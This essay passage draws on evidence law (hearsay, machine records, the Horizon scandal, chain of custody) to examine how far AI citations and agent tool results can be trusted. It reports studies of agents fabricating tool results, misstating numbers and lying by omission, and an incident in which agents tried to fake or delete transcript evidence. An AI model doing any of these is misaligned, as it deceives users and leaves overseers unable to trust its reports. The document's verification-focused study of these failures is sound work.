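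The requirement that the witness's memory has failed guards against false claims of forgetting. Rule 612 guards against witnesses reciting a document instead of remembering, by letting the opponent inspect any document the witness uses on the stand, ask questions about it and introduce the relevant parts. vLex's *§ 21.06 Right of Inspection* gives the example of a lawyer who hands over a note telling the witness to answer "yes" to the next two questions. If the witness read the document before testifying, the judge decides whether the opponent may see it. A House committee, quoted in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), feared that an automatic right to see such documents would lead to "fishing expeditions" through everything a witness had read. Michigan Courts' *Refreshing Recollection* suggests that judges have the document taken away once the witness says the memory has returned.

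### Two kinds of knowledge in one model

Nobody can take the document away from a model in the middle of an answer, as they could with a witness. What the model learned in training is spread across billions of parameters, the retrieved passages are in its input, and both can affect every word it generates. If the two agree, the answer reads the same whichever one produced it.

A cited claim therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the source produced it. Suppose a model correctly writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A page that names the capital supports the claim, while a page about Berlin's nightlife does not, but the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without either page. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores all three properties separately and tests a source's influence by removing it and checking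 whether the answer or its citations change.

An agent's notes resemble Clark's receipt in the version where her memory is gone. By the fortieth step the contract may no longer be in the model's input, and rereading a note about it doesn't bring back the text. Any detail the model gives that isn't in the note comes from training or guesswork. The conditions of Rule 803(5) are a reasonable guide. The agent should write the note while the contract is still in its input, and copy the decisive words exactly. But the model can't vouch for the accuracy of an old note, just as Reginald Taylor wouldn't vouch for his statement, so the software should store the original passage with the note.

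### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the source supports the statement and helped to cause it. They were worried about post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers.

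The model first answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, where it supported nothing, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

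These figures show that the model often cites passages because they contain the right words. They are weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken the answer from a good passage and then added a bad citation.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question, here "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The signals at the answer itself were not among those that affected it most. So in this model, the process that adds a citation can run alongside the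 process that produces the answer without depending on it. Whether larger models work the same way is an open question.

### Changing the date in the document

A more direct test is to change a fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six open models of up to 14 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
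2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it throughout the passages with a false one.
3. The model answers the same question again.
4. If it gives the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original number, it used its memory. If it gives neither, the case does not count.

In one case, the passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began. The model wrote 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages anyway. In another, the passages gave 1967 as the year Apple released the first iPhone, and the model repeated this.

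The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, the share rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

The rates depend heavily on how far the new date is from the true one. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date moved by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when it moved by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often the model wrongly relies on memory. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen's largest model did better still, giving the date in the passages, stating the date from its memory, and warning that the source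 looked wrong.

An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates. The software changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When the researchers corrected this, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard check, in which a small language model judges whether the passages support the claim. It did no better than chance at telling claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, where the passage does agree and even a perfect checker of support would have nothing to detect. But it does not explain their result, because the edited passages in the experiment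 contradicted the claims from memory and the checker still missed the contradictions. The failure in the test seems to be due to a weak checker.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

It is easier to measure whether a document supports an answer than whether it caused the answer, and many systems cite documents that don't support what they say. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and let them search the web. The researchers then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the specific claim.

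For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported the claims only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result from an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% in deep research agents.

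More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured how often the cited page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models get worse at matching facts to their source pages as the amount of material grows.

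Part of the fall may come from the method. A language model judged each pair of claim and citation separately, so a sentence that combined facts from three pages could fail three times even if the pages together supported it. Longer research probably produces more such sentences. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have attached it to claims it was not meant to support. The percentages measure only whether the cited pages support a claim, so an unsupported claim may still be correct. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

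### Recording the evidence for each claim

One remedy is claim-level provenance, a record that links each claim to the exact passage that supports it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log of an agent's searches is not enough, because it shows what the agent did but not which evidence supports which sentence. They also want the record to include evidence that contradicts a claim. For "the pump was one day late", the record would link to the amendment, the definition of delivery and the carrier's scan, and list the supplier's email as conflicting evidence. They propose measuring such records by how many claims they cover, whether the links are sound, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort an audit takes.

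A model that records its evidence after writing the answer can choose that evidence as selectively as it chooses a citation. It is safer to make the model select the passages first and write each claim from them. Software can then prove that a passage was in the input before the model wrote the claim. This corresponds to Rule 602's requirement that witnesses had an opportunity to observe what they testify about. The check catches citations to pages the model never opened, but it does not prove that the model used the passage.

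Proving that the model used a document takes much more computation. Repeating the experiment with changed dates means generating a new answer for every claim. ContextCite, which removes random parts of the input and measures the effect, runs the model 32 to 256 times per claim, or up to 25,600 times for a report with 100 claims. Removing sources can also miss one the model relied on. If the email and an invoice both give 3 March, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used it.

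Of the methods Abbas and colleagues tested, the one that needs the least computation runs the model twice per claim, with and without the documents, and compares the model's confidence in a number. If the documents make little difference, the number may have come from memory. But the method mostly detects whether the model could produce the number from memory, not whether it did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values without any documents, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited passages.

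Flags based on this method may do more harm than good. If missing a claim from memory is c times as costly as a false alarm, flagging helps only when:

share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct, and the best result was 45%. If a missed claim is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17%. Flagging 35% of the claims from Qwen's largest model would then reduce the total harm from errors by 46%, though a reader would have many flags to check.

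### Claims that need no source

A record for every claim would also be tiresome to read, and courts do not require evidence for every fact. Rule 201, in the text printed by the U.S. Congress, lets a judge take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without proof, if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute". The fact must either be generally known in the court's area or be easy to determine accurately from sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned. A party can ask to be heard before or after the judge decides. The jury must accept the fact in a civil case but may refuse to in a criminal case.

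An agent can say that 6 March is later than 5 March without a source, and it can take the day of the week from a calendar. But it needs evidence to say that the supplier is often late, because the supplier could reasonably dispute that. The model's confidence is not a good reason to omit a source, just as neither ground in Rule 201 depends on how sure the judge feels. Whether a fact is generally known also depends on the audience. Everyone in the purchasing department may know that the warehouse closes on Sundays, but the supplier's lawyer may not.

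Models do not always cite sources for the claims that need them. Wallat and colleagues describe a user who asked how long the character Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cited several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the only part that answered the question.

If a model answers from memory, Wallat and colleagues think it should cite itself or leave out the citation. It could cite itself with a label such as "general knowledge". The right to be heard suggests that a user should then be able to ask for a source, and that the system should tell the user if it cannot find one.

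### Does it matter where the answer came from?

A reader who opens the amendment and finds "5 March" has the evidence, whether the model took the date from the document or from memory. People often remember a fact and look up the reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference is good. Using the source also doesn't make an answer true. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model followed its passages when it wrongly dated the iPhone to 1967, but gave the right date for the Seljuk Empire when it ignored them. If a model's memory and a document agree independently, the agreement is slightly better evidence than the document alone.

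But a passage's agreement with the answer means much less if the model settled on the answer first and then picked the one passage out of five that matched. The reader sees the supporting passage and never learns about the other four. Checking is also hard because, as Wallat and colleagues point out, legal and medical documents are complex, and judging whether they support an answer can require understanding them in detail. Van Dort and Heuss add that citations matter most to people who lack the expertise to assess the source.

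A source that supports the answer seems to be enough for a reader who can understand it and also looks for conflicting documents. Developers have a stronger reason to care whether the document caused the answer, since an answer from memory will not change when the document does.

Developers can test this with little effort in the pump case. The contract is private, so the model is unlikely to have learned its deadline in training. It is more likely to use a meaning of "delivery" learned from the thousands of other contracts in its training data. Suppose clause 2 defines delivery as arrival at the manufacturer's door. In a test copy, a developer could change the definition to the moment the supplier hands the pump to the carrier. The answer should then change from one day late to two days early. If the agent still answers "one day late" and cites clause 2, it is probably relying on what contracts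 usually mean by the word.

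## Records made by machines

A driver who wrote "delivered 6 March" in a notebook would be a declarant, and the supplier could object to the notebook as hearsay. That objection fails against a date that a scanner's clock added automatically, because the hearsay rule covers only what people assert. But the clock may be wrong, so courts need another way to test a machine's output. AI agents need one too, since much of what they read in a long task comes from other programs.

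### A pin on a map

US border agents arrested a man named Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the country illegally. He said he had still been in Mexico. One of the agents had recorded where the arrest took place on a handheld GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a pin at those coordinates, north of the border.

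In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that neither the image nor the pin was hearsay. The image was like a photograph, which makes no assertion. A Google Earth user can drag a pin anywhere and type any label beside it, and the judges said such a pin would be hearsay because the user is in effect saying "it happened here". But if the user types only the coordinates, the program places and labels the pin. The trial record did not show which method had produced this pin, so the judges typed in the coordinates themselves, and an identical pin appeared.

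The pin was accurate only if the coordinates were, and those came from a person reading a device. In English criminal cases, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party relying on the output to prove that the information was accurate. An agent that types a consignment number into a tracking service is in the same position as the person who typed the coordinates.

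American courts apply the no-declarant reasoning to much more complex machines. Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* describes *Malia v. State Farm* (2025), in which an insurer relied on a wind report that combined storm models, radar data and AI. The policyholder called the report hearsay, but the court disagreed, citing an earlier case about fax logs. The ruling is correct under the definition of hearsay, but a storm reconstruction can go wrong in many more ways than a fax log. The article adds that if someone gives a chatbot their own account of events, a court would probably treat the output as that person's own statement, reworded.

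### Showing that the process is accurate

The usual substitute for the hearsay rule is Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that made it and showing that the process or system "produces an accurate result". The drafters had X-rays and computers in mind. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person show this in a written certificate instead of testifying, if the opponent gets notice and a chance to challenge it.

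*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, found only nineteen federal opinions on authentication under Rule 901(b)(9) between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two of them. One opinion, from Mississippi, concerned data on a UPS truck's movements. The data came with certificates, but the court held that the data was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The pump's carrier could easily make the same mistake.

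The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses authenticity with reliability. A Google Earth screenshot can be authentic even if Google Earth is wrong. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless said that a party facing an authenticity objection "would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy". The Texas essay suggests that repeal would cause little disruption, because a witness who knows the system could usually authenticate its output. But that witness would not have to show that the system was accurate, so another rule would have to require that.

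An accuracy test suits a calibrated instrument. The reading on a scale has three parts:

reading = true value + constant error + random error

A technician can test the scale with a one-kilogram reference weight. If the scale shows 1.01 kilograms every time, it reads ten grams too high, and it will probably do the same for the next parcel of about that weight.

A language model's errors are not constant, so no one can correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. It may summarise a hundred simple contracts correctly and then get the first amended one wrong. Its errors can also be large, because a model that confuses two clauses can give a date that is months out. It may also answer the same question differently the second time. Whether a model "produces an accurate result" depends on the question and the document, so a single certificate of accuracy would mean very little.

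Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, is stricter. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A judge can ask about a method's known error rate, which is more useful to ask about a model than whether it works.

### Errors inside the machine

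Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machines deserve the kind of scrutiny courts give witnesses. If a fact-finder has to rely on a machine's output for the truth of a fact, the lack of a human declarant does not make the machine more trustworthy. Roth described "black box" dangers that parallel the dangers of hearsay.

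A machine's programming can make it produce falsehoods, even though it has no motive to lie. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Output can also be ambiguous or imprecise, as when a program reports a "match" without stating how close a match has to be. A machine can also misanalyse an event because its designers made a bad assumption, an operator entered the wrong data, or a part wore out.

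These errors are hard to find from the output alone. In a 2016 New York murder case, one program for analysing DNA mixtures implicated the defendant and a rival program did not, and it was impossible to tell from the results which program was right.

Roth proposed several remedies. She wanted standards for designing and operating machines before anyone uses them in a case, and rules that give the other side access to a machine before trial to look for faults. She also wanted judges to test reliability, opponents to be able to impeach a machine with its earlier errors, and jurors to receive instructions about its limits. She thought the law might require corroboration for some kinds of machine evidence.

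Most of these checks are easier for an AI developer than for a defendant. A defendant may have to fight a manufacturer for access to a breath-testing device, while a developer can usually test a software tool with a thousand questions in an afternoon. Corroboration is also easy to arrange if the second source does not draw on the same database as the first.

### The presumption that computers work

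Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required parties in England to prove that a computer was working before they could use its output. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it. That left courts with a common-law presumption, described in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

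Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission in 1995 to support the change. A few years later, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office charged the people who ran the branches with theft and fraud. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports 736 prosecutions over 15 years. In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

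The presumption meant that defendants needed evidence that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, told the government that defendants in such cases had struggled to get system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly.

Opinions differ on how far the presumption was to blame. In a press release, the UK government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no presumption could prevent. The old test was also weak. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's till computer was working, and a Post Office manager could have said much the same about Horizon. Still, a party that does not have to show its system is reliable has little reason to look for faults, so the presumption must have made the failures easier.

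A group of nine experts raised a deeper objection in 2020. They called the presumption unsafe, the Law Gazette reports, because it implies that a computer either works or does not. Horizon handled most transactions correctly and got some badly wrong. A witness could honestly have testified that it worked, and the jury would have learned nothing from that about a particular shortfall in a particular branch.

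Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Amendment 61, proposed in the House of Lords in February 2026, would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and warned that AI made the problem more urgent. By the debate on 10 March, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, peers were discussing a narrower plan that relied on the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the branch managers, complained that the plan left the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix".

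Agents usually make the same presumption about their tools. If a tracking service returns "delivered", the agent continues as if the pump had arrived. The person who reads the answer has no more access to the carrier's error logs than the defendants had to Fujitsu's. A developer can at least keep the raw tool results, so that anyone who doubts an answer can examine them.

### A rule for AI evidence

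American courts have no special rule for AI output. An expert who relies on an AI program must satisfy Rule 702, but a technician who runs the program and prints its answer may not have to. The 2025 draft of Rule 707 tried to close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to machine output whenever a witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

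According to Furman, the committee received 59 written comments on the draft by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, criticized the exemption. It pointed out that a Google Maps search is very different from a mercury thermometer, and that the thermometer, one of the draft's own examples, isn't a machine that generates anything. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence instead of keeping it out.

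Others saw no need for a rule. The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. One witness, whose testimony is in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. But a federal public defender told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing AI analysis offered this way. Both may be right, because a search of case law would miss disputes that never reach a published opinion.

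The May 2026 redraft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". It dropped the exemption for simple instruments, but it does not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The redraft ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

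A note to the redraft suggests what judges should consider:

- whether the training data represents the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it;
- whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works.

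The note says a judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. An opponent can attack the output with reports, expert testimony or examples of the system contradicting itself, but cannot cross-examine the system. Jurors may therefore find the output harder to discount than the testimony of an expert they have watched under questioning, so the note suggests telling them not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

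The committee planned to present the redraft to technologists and litigators at its autumn meeting. Law360 reported in November that officials may still shelve the project. Even if they go ahead, the rule could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas essay's calculation.

One alternative is to treat an AI's statements like a person's. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a proposal by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His change would block that testimony unless an exception applied. The fix would be simple, but several exceptions depend on things a model lacks, such as money to lose or a professional duty, so a model's statement against its own interest is no more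 likely to be right.

The redraft ordinarily requires an expert and treats validation tests as exceptional, but for grounding the tests are more useful than the expert. An expert could explain how language models work in general without knowing whether a model had read clause 7 of the pump contract correctly.

### Three kinds of tool result

A sensor reading, a database query result and a model's summary fail in different ways, but an agent receives all three as text in a tool result, and the format does not indicate this difference.

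Police use a program called Cellebrite to extract data from phones. Roth told the committee that its output needs different treatment depending on whether the program merely copies messages or also infers who the owner's key contacts are. Similarly, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing, separates rule-based systems, semi-automated ones and complex probabilistic ones in its advice to the British government. For an agent's tools, the division might look like this:

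| Tool result | Common hidden error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The device or its clock is off | Calibration: compare it with a known standard |
| Database query | The query asks the wrong question | Query correctness: check the fields and filters, and try records with known answers |
| Model's summary | It omits, broadens or invents something | Validation: compare many summaries with answers that people have checked |

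A query result can mislead even when the database runs the query correctly. If the pump travelled in two crates with separate consignment numbers, a query for one number won't return the record for the other. An empty result may mean that the pump never arrived, or that the agent left out a hyphen, so it supports "no record matched this number" but not the much stronger claim "no delivery recorded". Because the agent writes its own queries, it should keep each query with its result.

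The danger with a model is testing it on too few cases. A model that gets one summary in a hundred wrong has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row, if its errors are independent.

The committee's question about similar circumstances matters because even a large test can mislead if the documents are too easy. Suppose a developer checks a model's summaries of 1,000 contracts and finds 5 mistakes on the 950 unamended contracts and 25 on the 50 amended ones. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate for amended contracts, such as the pump contract, is 50%.

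In tests by Hirsch and colleagues, one system's extracts from single pages were far more accurate than its summaries of several search results. An agent that trusts both equally will misjudge at least one. Tool makers could help by labelling each result as a measurement, a stored record or generated text, because an agent often can't tell which it has received. If a tracking service returns "your parcel arrived on 6 March", the sentence might come from a database or a chatbot.

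### Text that nobody vouches for

*LLM-generated text is not testimony (2025)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason to distrust model-written text. People who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it. Others can remember whether they were right, trace the claim back to whoever first made it, and question the speakers about what they meant, which the essay compares to cross-examination in court. According to the essay, nobody is accountable in these ways for text from a language model, so sharing it as if a person had written it is a kind of pretence.

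One commenter replied with a story about a live role-playing game in which the players spoke as their characters, who had no reputations to protect and were not sincerely asserting anything. The characters still worked together to solve a logic puzzle about the game's magic system, and whether their solution was right did not depend on whether anyone meant it.

The reply seems correct about truth. A thermometer has no reputation to lose, but people rely on it because they can check it. A model with a measured error rate on similar documents may deserve more trust than a careless colleague who signs everything. An organisation can also be responsible for what a model tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice about refunds from its website chatbot, rejecting the idea that the airline was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

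But the essay also argues, more narrowly, that even if language models had minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who passes it on. The reply does not refute this claim, which matters for the one-page summary of the pump contract. That summary deserved trust partly because the colleague had a duty to get the date right. If the colleague asked a chatbot for the summary and forwarded it unread, the colleague's name adds almost no reason to trust it, and the summary should be tested as a model's output. An agent that finds such a document should ask whether the colleague checked it against the contract.

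### The carrier's log

The "delivered" entry in the carrier's log combines several kinds of information. A scanner read the consignment number from the barcode, and its clock supplied the time. The driver may have entered the word "delivered" by pressing a button at the manufacturer's door, which would make it a person's statement that the business records exception probably covers. But some software might infer delivery when the van stops near the address, and the carrier would then need to know how often such inferences are right.

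To use the automatic parts in court, the manufacturer could ask the carrier's records manager for a certificate under Rule 902(13). After the UPS case, the certificate should explain how the carrier sets its scanners' clocks and how it knows that the system records deliveries accurately. Confirming that the printout came from the carrier's computer would not be enough.

An agent can test the log with less work. It can check that the consignment number matches the order and that the entry records a scan rather than an estimated date, since tracking pages often show both in the same place. It can test the clock by comparing the log with a delivery whose time the warehouse recorded separately.

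The agent should also check the time zone. Many databases store times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in early March. If the manufacturer's warehouse is in New York and the driver scanned the pump there at 8 p.m. on 5 March, the database would record 1 a.m. on 6 March. An agent that copied that date would report that the pump missed the 5 March deadline by a day, even though it arrived on time and the scanner, database and query all worked properly.

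## Proving what an agent's tools returned

Even when a tracking service returns the right date, an agent can report a different one. It can also report a date without having called the service. A reader who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether either has happened. Courts have a similar problem with physical evidence. A laboratory report on a bag of powder proves nothing about a defendant unless the powder came from that defendant, so the prosecution has to account for the bag between the arrest and the test. This account, called the chain of custody, identifies who held the item at each stage and when, and relies on seals, labels and signatures to reveal whether anyone changed or swapped it.

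### Unlabelled vials

Between 2011 and 2013, US police intercepted several UPS packages that they linked to a man named Sherman Mitchell. The packages contained bottles of amber liquid. A detective took a one-ounce sample from each bottle, put it in a vial, and photographed the vial beside a card with a case number and an exhibit number, but he did not label the vials. At trial, nobody who had sealed the vials into evidence bags identified those bags, and the prosecution could not show exactly how the bags had reached the laboratory. The chemist, who found the drug PCP, testified that he had checked the seals for tampering and compared the numbers on the bags with those in the laboratory's tracking system.

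In *United States of America v. Sherman Mitchell*, Henderson (2016) held that the prosecution had met its burden, "albeit not with flying colors", and that the jury could hear the laboratory results. The prosecution had to make it reasonably probable that nobody had confused or altered the samples, but did not have to account for every minute. The same case and exhibit numbers appeared on the cards, the bags and the reports, and the bags had reached the laboratory within days.

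Once a party has shown that much, gaps in the chain usually affect the weight of the evidence and not its admissibility, because the standard for authentication is low. If a reasonable jury could find that the vial held liquid from the bottle, jurors can weigh any remaining doubt themselves. A bad enough break can still keep the item out. Courts also presume that the police did not tamper with items in their custody unless there is evidence that they did. A Seventh Circuit ruling on FindLaw applies these principles to recorded telephone calls.

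Interchangeable items need a stricter chain of custody. vLex describes *State v. Conley*, a drug case in which the defendant objected to both the LSD and some marked banknotes as evidence. The police had recorded the banknotes' serial numbers, which identify them however many people have handled them, but one dose of LSD looks like any other. The chain also matters more when an item's condition is in dispute, as when a DNA sample may be contaminated.

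Text is about as interchangeable as evidence can be, since the characters "delivered 6 March" are the same whether the carrier's server sent them or a language model generated them. It is also hard to presume that nobody has tampered with a log that agents can edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, with limited success in faking tool calls.

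### Results that no tool returned

Most fabricated tool results involve no attack. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models. Among the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the share with fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

The software around the models was partly to blame. The proprietary models produced 469 wrong answers without a tool call, and in 462 of those cases the model wrote the tool request and the final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the model's prediction of what the tool would return. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with a built-in function for calling them. A developer can prevent this failure by making the model stop after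 each request.

Tools that partly work may be more dangerous than tools that fail completely. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that retried a failing call at least three times made up a result in 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. Agents that retried at most once made up a result in 20.7% of cases. The paper's explanation is that agents accept partial data as complete and build an answer on it. The retry counts are weak support for this, because a partial result is returned as a success, leaving no failed call to retry. Agents also made up results in 11% to 15% of cases when a tool denied permission, a response that can't be mistaken for data.

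An agent can also misstate a result it did receive. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had three models explain credit card recommendations that another program had computed. The models had to list the numbers and evidence behind each claim, and software compared these lists with the program's output. In 150 explanations each, GPT-4o-mini made 388 errors in numbers, Llama-3.3-70B made 182 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none. These counts include harmless differences of format, such as 2400.0 for 2400.00. Each model also cited the wrong kind of evidence for a claim between 885 and 985 times. The software checked only what the models listed, so it would have missed a wrong number that appeared only in the prose.

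Anthropic tests its own models for related failures. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, the tests check whether the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents content when inputs are missing. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) summarises an earlier test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a search tool whose results the user would not see. When the testers inserted fake results, the model sometimes lied by omission about Anthropic. Checking each sentence of an answer against the tool results would not catch an omission, since every sentence could be accurate.

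### Receipts that the model cannot forge

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes something like a sealed evidence bag for tool results. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, also creates a receipt for each one. The receipt contains:

- an identifier, the tool's name and the time;
- a hash of the request and a hash of the raw result;
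- the number of results, and key facts such as names, dates and prices;
- a signature, which is a code computed from the receipt and a secret key.

The model does not have the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran. It receives the raw result and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to label each claim in its answer with a receipt and a source of knowledge. The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy whose theory of knowledge dates from around the second century, and from later thinkers who added knowledge of absence. Applied to the pump, they would work like this:

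| Source of the claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (tool output) | "The log has a delivery entry for 6 March" | Compare it with the receipt |
| Inference | "The pump was one day late" | Confirm that receipts contain the premises |
| Comparison | "The last pump arrived faster" | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Testimony (outside source) | "The carrier's website reports delays that week" | Confirm that the agent fetched the page |
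| Absence | "The log has no earlier attempt" | Confirm that the search returned nothing |
| None | "Drivers usually scan at the door" | Mark it as unsupported |

These labels are more useful than a simple pass or fail. "The pump was one day late" appears in no tool result, so a strict checker would reject it and a lenient one would accept it as a recorded fact. Labelling it as an inference lets the reader judge the reasoning.

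Basu tested the system on 1,800 made-up exchanges in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each consisted of a request, some tool results and an answer. The answer was correct in 600 exchanges, and each of the other 1,200 contained one of six kinds of planted error, with 200 of each kind.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| A claim that nothing was found, when there were results | 91.3% |
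| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A link that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Links are harder to verify because an agent may delegate research to another agent whose tool calls the runtime cannot see. The software has no receipts for those calls, so it fetches each cited page again. This fails if the site blocks the request or the page has changed.

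Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the correct answers. But the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their separate rates, which is only 87%. The best rival method, a classifier that looked for suspicious features in the text, caught 68%. The comparison favours receipts, because most of the planted errors contradicted something a receipt records. A misleading paraphrase could go undetected. Errors were also far more common in the test than would be expected in use. If one answer in twenty contained an error, nearly half of the warnings would be false alarms.

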